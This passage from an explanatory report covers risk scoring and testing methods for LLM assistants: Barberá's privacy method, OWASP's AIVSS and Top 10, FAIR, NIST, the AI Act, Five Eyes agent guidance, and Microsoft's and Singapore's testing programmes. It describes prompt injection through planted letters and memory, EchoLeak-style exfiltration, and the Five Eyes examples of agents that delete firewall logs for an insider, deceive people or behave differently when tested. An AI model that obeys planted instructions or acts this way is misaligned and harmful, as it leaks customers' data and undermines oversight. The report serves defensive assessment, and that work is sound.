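A failure's severity depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm. The retailer can honour a return period that its assistant invented, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's illness to a stranger. Safeguards can reduce either likelihood or severity, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. For example, a filter makes leaks rarer, while limiting the assistant to one customer's file at a time makes each leak smaller.

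### Barberá's scoring method

Barberá turns these judgements into scores, but only for privacy and data protection risks. Her report describes several ways to rate a risk and works through one in detail. The European Data Protection Board commissioned the report, but the views are hers and not necessarily the Board's.

For each risk, the assessor scores seven criteria from 1 to 4 and averages them to get a probability level. The last column shows Barberá's scores for a data breach in her main example, a customer chatbot.

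| Probability criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Once a year or less | Continuous or daily | 3 |
| Exposure to high-risk scenarios | No sensitive or high-stakes use | Critical settings such as healthcare | 1 |
| Historical precedents | No similar failures in comparable systems | Frequent and significant failures | 3 |
| Environmental factors | Stable outside conditions | Outside conditions create constant risks | 1 |
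| System robustness | Several layers of safeguards | No safeguards, or frequent failures | 2 |
| Data quality and integrity | Accurate and complete data | Seriously inaccurate or incomplete data | 3 |
| Human oversight and expertise | Highly trained, effective operators | Untrained or ineffective operators | 2 |

An average of 1.0–1.5 counts as Unlikely, 1.6–2.5 as Low, 2.6–3.5 as High and 3.6–4.0 as Very High.

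The assessor scores severity on eleven criteria. Seven of them are "stoppers": the right affected, the sensitivity of the data, the vulnerability of the people, the purpose of the processing, the number of people affected, reversibility, and how long the harm lasts. The other four are the setting, the speed at which the harm develops, accountability, and knock-on effects. The assessor averages all eleven scores, but the highest stopper score overrides the average. Irreversible harm therefore gets the maximum severity, however low the other scores are.

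A matrix combines the two levels into a rating.

| Severity | Unlikely | Low probability | High probability | Very High probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very Significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

Every rating in the last row is "Very high", so a safeguard that only makes a catastrophic harm rarer can't improve its rating.

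### The kitchen-equipment chatbot

In Barberá's example, a company that sells kitchen equipment is designing a chatbot for customers who have logged in. It will use a rented model and look up customer records through RAG, much like the retailer's assistant. Engineers, security and privacy staff and, ideally, customer representatives study a diagram of the data flows and identify eight risks:

- a data breach caused by weak protection;
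- training data that the company wrongly treats as anonymous;
- harm to people's rights, for example through biased or inaccurate answers;
- failure to honour people's rights over their data;
- unlawful reuse of data for another purpose;
- storage without a time limit;
- unlawful transfer to other countries;
- collection of more data than necessary.

The chatbot doesn't exist yet, so the team has few test results, and Barberá's scores are fictitious. For a data breach, the seven probability scores average 2.14, which is Low. The eleven severity scores average 2.27, which would be Limited, but two stoppers, the right affected and the number of people, have a score of 3. That raises the severity to Significant, and Low probability with Significant severity gives a High risk. The other seven risks are also High.

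The company then applies the acceptance criteria it set for this chatbot. It won't accept any risk that could lead to a violation of data protection law. Attempts at re-identifying people and at membership inference must each succeed less than 1% of the time. (The company would have to define success carefully for membership inference, because guessing is right half the time when half the test records come from the training data.) The error rate in its datasets must not exceed 5%.

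An organisation can generally reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The company decides that only reducing it is workable. It can encrypt data, limit what customers may enter, restrict retrieval to approved records, filter sensitive details out of answers and delete old data. After these measures the probability is still Low but the severity falls to Limited, so the residual risk is Medium, which Barberá describes as "not yet acceptable".

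The company can then strengthen its access controls, prepare an incident response plan, or document why it can tolerate the remaining risk. Barberá also suggests revisiting insurance or supplier agreements. Insurance is uncertain because some insurers now sell cover for AI losses while others exclude them.

With this method, a critic can see which judgement produced a rating and dispute it. But averaging the scores can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a red team found that attacks on the chatbot nearly always succeed, and the company raised the robustness score for a data breach from 2 to 4. The average would rise only to 2.43, so the probability would stay Low and the rating would not change. Barberá allows assessors to give some criteria more weight, which would help, but someone has to choose the weights.

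Averaging can also hide improvements. If the company earned the best possible scores for robustness, data quality and oversight while the other four scores stayed the same, the average would be 1.57, just too high for Unlikely. Barberá also doesn't show which severity scores fell after the safeguards. Under the stopper rule, a breach could be rated Limited only if the score for the number of people affected dropped from 3 to 2, which means no more than 1,000 people. Encryption alone would not lower that score, though tighter limits on retrieval might.

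All eight risks start as High and end as Medium, so the ratings do not help the company decide which to tackle first. Measured failure rates could distinguish them. Barberá recommends using test results to estimate probability and comparing those results with thresholds, but the system in this example is too early in development for that.

### Why CVSS fits these failures badly

Security teams commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. Assessors record where an attacker must be, how complex the attack is, and what privileges and user actions it requires. They also rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates this damage separately for the vulnerable system and for other systems the attack reaches through it. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical.

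CVSS suits a specific flaw that can be fixed. EchoLeak, for example, took data out of Copilot by a specific route, which Microsoft could close. CVSS is much less suited to a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, because it has no field for a success rate. The nearest fields, attack complexity and attack requirements, have only two settings each, so an instruction that works once in 200 attempts could get the same score as one that works half the time.

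Another difficulty is that the harm a flaw can do depends on the system it is in. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. CVSS lets organisations adjust a score for their own environment, but it has no specific measure of an agent's freedom to act. It also does not suit errors such as an invented return period, which involves no attacker and no technical flaw to score.

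### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 came out in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics:

- acting without human approval;
- access to powerful tools;
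- taking instructions in ordinary language;
- using information about its surroundings to make decisions;
- behaving differently when given the same input;
- making decisions that are hard to trace;
- keeping a memory between sessions;
- changing its identity or permissions;
- working with other agents;
- modifying itself.

The score then comes from two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

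AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if no attack is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, and because AI can quickly turn a published demonstration into a usable attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

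In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection over a long period to shift an online assistant's goal, until it gives users inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage is small. The ten factors add up to 6.5, with maximum scores for memory, variable behaviour and several others. The uplift is therefore 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which is rated High.

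When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises changing the agent instead of focusing on the technical flaw. The owner could shorten the agent's memory, remove tools or require more human approval. This advice is useful to the retailer, which controls those settings but not the model.

The formulas don't use a measured attack success rate. If the retailer cut the rate from 10% to 1%, the score would change only if the assessor moved the safeguards into a stronger category. Rating them as strong would reduce the example's score from 7.1 to 4.7, and no flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 factor for strong safeguards as provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

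Without safeguards, the scores bunch together at the top. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but OWASP rates seven Critical and the other three High. It warns users not to average scores across findings or treat the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful, because the scores rank findings rather than measure a quantity. The same caution applies to the formulas, which add and multiply rough judgements. OWASP is working on decision trees that would turn a severity band into a specific course of action.

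### Putting a price on a leak

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses risk in money by estimating how often a loss is likely to happen and how large it is likely to be. One sample result in the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence Cyber Risk Playbook* is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive company information through an LLM in the next year.

*A FAIR perspective on generative AI risks and frameworks*, by Elastic, a software company that uses FAIR for its own security, applies the method to a fictitious customer-service chatbot. The analyst first identifies the business decision the analysis should support, then defines the threat (prompt injection), the asset (the customer and company data that the chatbot handles) and the loss event (the extraction of that data). The analyst then traces the chain from an attacker's first contact to the final loss and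 estimates each step. Elastic expects more attempts against a chatbot with many users and attractive data.

The estimates should come from the company's own logs if possible, and otherwise from industry data or in-house experts. Where there is no data, Elastic notes that the range can run from 0% to 100%, often with 50% as the most likely value. Analysts can narrow the range using what they know about the system. For example, a heavily customised model may have weaknesses that fewer people have tested for.

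A test result can replace some of this guesswork. FAIR uses the term "susceptibility" for the chance that an attempt turns into a loss, and the FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* links it to the strength of an organisation's controls. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year on the retailer's assistant and each leak costs €50,000. If susceptibility could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the expected loss is between zero and €1 million a year, and the 50% default gives €500,000. If realistic tests of the whole system show that 3% of attempts succeed, the expected loss falls to €30,000, so the default greatly overstates the risk for a system that resists most attacks.

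The number of attempts is now the least certain part of the estimate, and 200 attempts instead of 20 would raise the loss to €300,000. A single known case isn't enough to estimate that number. Smilanich and Gust's *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 1* builds a scenario on the Samsung engineers who pasted secrets into ChatGPT. That incident shows that the scenario is realistic, but not how many companies should expect it each year.

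FAIR also measures the organisation's loss, whereas Barberá's severity criteria concern harm to the people whose data the organisation holds. If a customer never learns that a stranger has read about their illness, the leak may cost the retailer nothing. The FAIR estimate would then be low, even though a data protection assessment should rate the harm as serious.

### How often do these failures happen?

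OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks, illustrates how hard it is to find out how often risks occur. Practitioners' judgement determined the earlier editions, but the 2026 edition, published in August, also drew on incident records (OWASP, 2026). According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 of them from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers could sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The community vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted the data to be able to change an entry's rank without letting one unusual year overrule hundreds of practitioners.

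| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Injected instructions, now including those hidden in images or audio or saved in memory |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Damage made possible by too many tools, permissions or freedoms |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from outside |
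| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that exhaust computing power or budgets |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False or unsupported output that people or software rely on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of instructions and other text that users shouldn't see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that search programs use |
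| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

Practitioners' votes and the incident records produced broadly similar rankings for disclosure and excessive agency. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident records, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account. Giving incidents more weight could have changed the list considerably.

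Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count for prompt injection: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If OWASP is right, the public record understates the danger to any company that relaxes its defences.

The count would also be low if practitioners overrate the threat. Researchers often give memorable demonstrations of injection attacks, but these show that an attack is possible, not that criminals use it. Most of the voters work in security, and the project's sponsors include companies that sell protection for AI systems. The vote may still be right, but these are reasons to want other evidence. OWASP's explanation is also plausible, since models and filters have improved, but a low count can't confirm it, because the count would be low whether the threat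 was rare or well defended against.

Classification may account for part of the gap. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while disclosure is an outcome, so a classifier could file a leak caused by injection under disclosure. The 1,075 records without enough detail to sort may also include some injections. A company may also find a customer's file in the wrong inbox and never discover that prompt injection caused the leak.

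Incident databases have other limits as measures of frequency. They count reports but not the conversations or documents in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. They also overrepresent failures that outsiders can see. A false citation in a court filing is public and easy to check, which could raise the count for misinformation, whereas a company may not disclose an email containing a prompt injection. An entry also need not involve harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), which concerns a study in which 88% of participants managed to exploit a chatbot. The monitor classes it as a "hazard" because nobody reported actual harm. A vulnerability database could likewise list EchoLeak, which Microsoft says affected no customers.

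Several kinds of evidence could show whether strong defences or exaggerated fears better explain the low count.

| Evidence | Expected if defences keep the count low | Expected if practitioners overrate the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of attempted injections, per million outside documents read | Many serious attempts that safeguards stopped | Few serious attempts |
| Losses at similar companies with weak defences | Clearly more than at well-defended ones | Few at either |
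| Undefended decoy assistants holding invented data | Criminals find and exploit them regularly | Criminals mostly leave them alone |

These comparisons could mislead because well-defended companies may also be better at noticing attacks, and so report more incidents while suffering fewer. Investigators would have to look equally hard at both groups and record the cause of each loss separately from its outcome. Both explanations could also be partly true if there are many crude attempts but few capable attackers.

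The retailer can gather some of this evidence itself by searching a random sample of its stored letters for hidden instructions. It can then estimate how many hostile letters it receives each year, a figure that was close to a guess in its calculation. The search will miss well-disguised instructions, so the estimate will be a minimum.

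## What do standards, regulators and laws ask for?

Almost nothing requires the retailer to run the tests described so far. The GDPR requires a DPIA if the assistant's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Most other documents are advisory or apply only to banks, public bodies or certain uses of AI. Some call for an assessment of how the system behaves, others of how it affects people or how well the organisation manages it.

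### How the system behaves

NIST lists twelve generative AI risks and suggests roughly 200 actions, which it groups under the four functions of the parent framework: govern, map, measure and manage. The table shows the actions most relevant to testing before release, with examples for the retailer.

| NIST's suggestion | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Set minimum thresholds and use them in the decision to release | No launch if more than 1% of refund answers are false |
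| Compare outputs with known facts, and check the sources they cite | Check answers against the current returns policy |
| Red-team for prompt injection, memorised text and disclosure of confidential data | Plant instructions in letters and search answers for other customers' details |
| Record which risks nobody can measure, and why | The number of hostile letters that will arrive |
| Have people outside the development team run red-teaming exercises | Ask customer-service staff, not the assistant's developers |
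| Reassess a supplier's model after adding retrieval | Test the rented model again with the retailer's documents |
| Give the results to whoever can approve the release | Send them to the manager who signs off the launch |

NIST leaves each organisation to set the thresholds. It also suggests planning how to halt a system that turns out to be too risky, and keeping a record of the instructions given to red teamers. Feffer and colleagues found that some published reports left out these instructions.

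NIST acknowledges that current tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting where people will use the system. A model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession, and attempts to jailbreak it may reveal little about the quality of its ordinary answers. NIST offers its testing practices for use until more rigorous methods mature.

All these actions are voluntary, and some may change because NIST is still revising the parent framework. The White House's order to remove references to misinformation names only that framework. It could also affect the testing advice, because NIST lists fact-checking of outputs under information integrity, the risk that includes misinformation, rather than under confabulation.

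US agencies have also begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as an executive order of 29 September requires. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

The Australian Government has added testing criteria for agents to its technical standard on AI, and says that agencies "must" meet them. They cover four subjects:

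- robustness, including whether the agent copes with unexpected inputs, stays within its access rights and completes its tasks;
- tools, including whether the agent picks the right one, passes it accurate information and gets consistent responses;
- the environment, meaning whether the surrounding systems, data and rules push the agent towards harmful behaviour;
- memory, including how accurately and quickly the agent stores and retrieves information.

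The criteria do not set a pass mark or a number of attempts. The memory criterion omits two failures researchers have found: false instructions planted in an agent's memory, and personal details that an assistant remembers and later discloses in the wrong setting. An agency would have to look for these under the robustness criterion, which includes hostile situations and data leakage. That criterion also includes letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This may reduce errors, but it is weak evidence that the output is correct, because a model can be biased towards its own answers.

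### How the system affects people

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. A system used to decide which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk. The retailer's assistant probably isn't, even though Barberá's method could rate several of its privacy risks High.

Article 27 requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital that wanted to use the system for emergency patients would have to set out:

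- how the system fits into its work;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harms those groups may suffer;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The hospital would also need a DPIA because the system processes health data. The two assessments overlap, since both describe the system, the risks to people and the planned safeguards. Article 27 therefore says that the rights assessment complements the DPIA where the DPIA already meets one of the article's requirements. The hospital could reuse the DPIA's description of the system and add what the DPIA lacks, such as the arrangements for oversight and complaints.

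Article 27 requires the hospital to take account of information from the provider (the company that developed the system or had it developed), but not to do any testing. Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using measures and probabilistic thresholds that it chose beforehand. The quality of the hospital's assessment will therefore depend partly on how much the provider discloses and on whether the provider tested the system in conditions like the hospital's.

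ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments for any AI system, whether or not the law classes it as high-risk. An assessment covers the system's benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, how it might fail, and how people could foreseeably misuse it. The standard also gives guidance on the process, including when to carry out an assessment, who approves it and which sensitive uses need closer review. The retailer could use it to assess the risk of an invented return period, which a DPIA would normally leave out.

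### How the organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, which is the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work. The organisation must decide how to judge AI risks, then assess and treat them, and consider the consequences for individuals and society. It must repeat these assessments at planned intervals and when it makes significant changes. It also carries out internal audits, and senior managers review the results.

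An independent body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. A supplier's certificate would give the retailer evidence that the supplier has a process for finding and handling AI risks. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so the retailer would still need the test results to know how often planted instructions succeed against the supplier's model.

Bank supervisors also examine how organisations manage AI. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, which the OCC's separate principles for managing the risk of banks' models do not cover (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include permitted use, human control, privacy, suppliers, cyber security, testing and internal audit.

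The OCC suggests classifying an AI system by what could happen if it fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the retailer should worry more about an assistant that can send email than about a more capable one that can't.

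The OCC's framework guides examiners and does not impose new duties. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it indicates what examiners may ask about.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which consists of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes and give an example of each.

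| Class | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool, then uses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who later compromises a component can reach customer accounts |
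| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys a malicious request | An insider asks an agent that installs updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A failure spreads through connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents pass on hallucinated results, and one then selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which part of the system caused an outcome | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered records hide the cause |

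An ordinary penetration test could find many of the privilege and configuration faults. The other three classes are harder to test because the harm may come from an ambiguous instruction or from several parts that each seem to work correctly. The agencies discuss hallucination under accountability and warn that one agent may accept another's false output as true.

#### Why the agencies don't rely on test results

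The agencies say that many methods for evaluating agents' security are still evolving. Small changes in wording can alter the results, which also vary by scenario and only partly reflect real use. The agencies say these limitations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and that agents may behave differently during a test.

They still recommend testing, and say testers should base scenarios on realistic threats and sample several responses to the same prompt. Testers should also vary the agent's tools, its freedom to act and the presence of other agents. Testing should continue throughout development, and organisations should run regular penetration tests and red-teaming exercises once the agent is in use.

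#### Analysing the whole system

The agencies also consider it insufficient to examine each component separately. They propose System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when no single part breaks. The analysis has four steps, shown here for the retailer:

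1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a stranger learning about a customer's illness, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. Staff set the assistant's rules, the assistant directs the email tool, and records of sent messages go back to staff.
3. It asks when each action would be unsafe. Sending an email could be unsafe if it went to the wrong person or left before a check had finished. Failing to send one could be unsafe if a customer needed a safety warning.
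4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about, including through hostile letters, misleading records and misunderstandings between people.

A STRIDE analysis would look for threats where data crosses a boundary. STPA starts from losses and actions, so it can also find harms that involve no attacker. For example, an analyst using it could find that nobody had set a rule for what the assistant may tell couriers, even if the search program, the assistant and the email tool all worked as designed.

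STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen, so the retailer would still need tests and records for that. The agencies give no worked example of STPA applied to an AI agent. They suggest a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for tracing the causes of an incident.

#### Low-risk tasks only

Until practices and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should start small, expand an agent's freedom in stages and require human approval for actions with serious effects. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

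This is a cautious position, given that the agencies report growing use of agents in critical infrastructure and defence. It is also practical, because an organisation can often judge how much harm a task could do even when it can't measure how often the agent will fail. The retailer's assistant would easily fit the advice if it only sent standard refund confirmations to the address on the customer's account. Letting it read letters about injuries and write to outsiders would be hard to reconcile with the advice.

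### Who must act, and when

| Document | Who it applies to | When to assess | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk | Before the processing starts | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
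| Australian Government criteria | Australian government agencies | Continuously | Worded as mandatory for agencies |
| OCC framework | Bank examiners | During supervision | Creates no new duties for banks |
| NIST actions | Any organisation | Before release and regularly afterwards | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | At planned intervals and after significant changes | Only through a contract or as a condition of certification |
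| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation | Throughout the system's life | No |
| Five Eyes guidance | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | From design to daily operation | No |

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only listed uses, so it now applies from 2 December 2027.

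Once the duty applies, an organisation must send the results of its assessment to the national authority that supervises the market, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update anything out of date.

Article 27 requires a rights assessment for only some uses of high-risk systems. The recruiter whose software scores CVs would be using a high-risk system, but a city council hiring staff with that software would have to do the assessment, while a private company that provides no public service would not. Public bodies are exempt when they use AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

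Article 27, the Australian criteria and the OCC framework do not apply to the retailer. Of the documents in the table, only the GDPR could require it to carry out an assessment today. Other laws may still make it liable for harm its assistant causes, as happened to Air Canada.

### One assessment or several?

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems because they run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. Established practices such as limiting access, monitoring and planning for incidents therefore apply to them. The agencies also think the distinction between AI risks and other security risks is disappearing as organisations build AI into more of their work.

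The OCC similarly tells bank examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It also does not require banks to define separately how much AI risk they are willing to accept (their risk appetite). It reasons that AI creates or changes risks in areas that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on combining information about cyber security, privacy, AI and other technology risks. Executives could use the combined information to compare these risks with each other and with other business risks, and decide where to spend money. The draft is open for comment until 7 December.

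ISO has separate standards for AI management systems and AI impact assessments because AI can cause harms that a security framework was not designed to find. The retailer's security staff know how to respond to a stolen password but may have no procedure for an assistant that gives worse advice to Telugu speakers. Under an AI management system, the retailer must make someone responsible for that problem and hold regular reviews, and it can earn a certificate that customers recognise.

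AZOP's *Webinar “AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations* (2025) describes Barberá's method as a complement to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority, requested the project. The law requires a DPIA for any kind of high-risk processing, so it does not specify how an LLM leaks data or which safeguards might help. Barberá's method supplies that detail but does not replace the DPIA.

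These positions are closer than they first appear. The Five Eyes agencies are writing about security, while ISO's standards also cover effects on people and society. The agencies accept that existing security tools and standards have gaps for AI agents, and that rules written for human staff don't always work for AI agents. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard, so an organisation can run both with one set of audits and reviews. NIST also suggests connecting new AI procedures to existing IT, legal and risk management.

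The table shows how much of a separate AI assessment would be new to the retailer if it already had a threat model and a DPIA.

| Subject | What the retailer already has | What a separate assessment would add |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | A data-flow diagram and a description of the processing | The model version, its instructions and the test conditions |
| Access rights and suppliers | Security tests and contract checks | Very little, apart from questions about the model |
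| Leaks of customer data | A record of the risk and planned safeguards | Measured leak rates |
| False answers | Coverage only where they concern a person | Error rates and the harm that errors cause |
| Over-reliance by staff and customers | Usually nothing | Most of the assessment |
| Response to incidents | A plan for security and data breaches | A procedure for harmful or false answers |

Duplicate assessments take extra time and can produce conflicting ratings. If the security team rates a leak as Medium and the AI team rates it as High, someone has to decide which rating to use. Each team may also wrongly assume that the other has checked something. If one team had examined only the model and the other only the ordinary software, both could have missed how the faults behind EchoLeak worked together.

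Full integration can also hide problems. If the retailer files an invented return period under customer complaints and a leak under data protection, staff may not notice that the same model caused both. A bank could have this problem too, because the OCC framework does not require banks to add up their AI risks. NIST suggests an inventory that lists the model behind each AI system, which would help without requiring a second assessment.

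Organisations may also miss some harms to other people when they describe every risk by its effect on themselves. NIST's draft describes risks by their effect on an organisation's finances, mission and reputation, so, like a FAIR estimate, it could leave out the harm to a customer who never learns of a leak.

It probably makes sense for the retailer to keep one list of risks and make one release decision, with both informed by extra tests and an assessment of effects on people. This is a judgement about costs and gaps, not a research finding. The Five Eyes agencies give reasons for integration but don't compare organisations that tried both approaches. A bank or hospital might reasonably choose a more formal, separate assessment because its AI systems can do more harm and Article 27 may soon require one.

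## What have organisations put in place before and after release?

The retailer still needs someone to decide how closely to examine the assistant, someone to test it, and someone with the authority to stop the launch. Microsoft publishes a yearly account of how it divides this work across its products. Singapore has tried having outside firms test applications that companies already use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

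### Sorting products by risk

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. That is too many to examine closely, so the process begins by sorting them. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software uses the answers to assign the product's requirements. Someone with no training in AI risk can therefore start a review. However, a wrong answer could subject a risky product to too few requirements, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting.

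Products with higher stakes go to a programme called Sensitive Uses. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as image recognition in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

The retailer's assistant probably wouldn't qualify while it only quotes the returns policy, but it might if customers began asking it what to do about a rash.

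The programme received more than 450 cases during the year. Over 30% involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% for financial services, or roughly 28 and 14 cases. The seller reviewed these systems to decide whether to supply them, so a hospital that buys one still has to decide whether to use it on its patients.

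Microsoft assesses impact both for AI in general and for individual products. It commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018 and another, on generative AI, in 2024. For each product, the development team identifies the relevant risks using a central catalogue of several dozen. The team behind MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate images from text, focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. The team behind MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, had to consider a wider range of risks because the model has many more uses.

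Product teams then run their own baseline tests, and central teams test the products with the greatest potential impact. Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. That is too few to cover 2,500 releases in depth, so most products presumably depend on their own team's tests and on automated measurement.

Microsoft's researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of LLM judges, and warned that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. In 2026 the company released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests that developers can rerun. Developers still have to write a good description. If the retailer's description doesn't mention couriers, the tests may not check what the assistant tells couriers.

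### Pairing deployers with testers in Singapore

Microsoft does most of its product testing itself, although it also hires outside firms. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot used outside testers from the start. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the pilot with its parent from February 2025. By May, according to the OECD, they had paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

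*Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) covers applications including an airport's virtual assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, a customer-service chatbot, a program that summarises medical reports, and an assistant for money-laundering investigators. The organisers chose whole applications because most safety work concentrates on the underlying models. An application can fail in more places than a model alone because it connects the model to existing data and processes. The AI Verify Foundation also notes that tolerance for error is lower in a clinic than in customer service, so an error rate that is acceptable in one application could rule out another.

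The Singapore Economic Development Board reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This is consistent with the international testing exercises, in which LLM judges often disagreed with people. The organisers had a reason to favour testing, because one of their aims was to build a market for testing firms.

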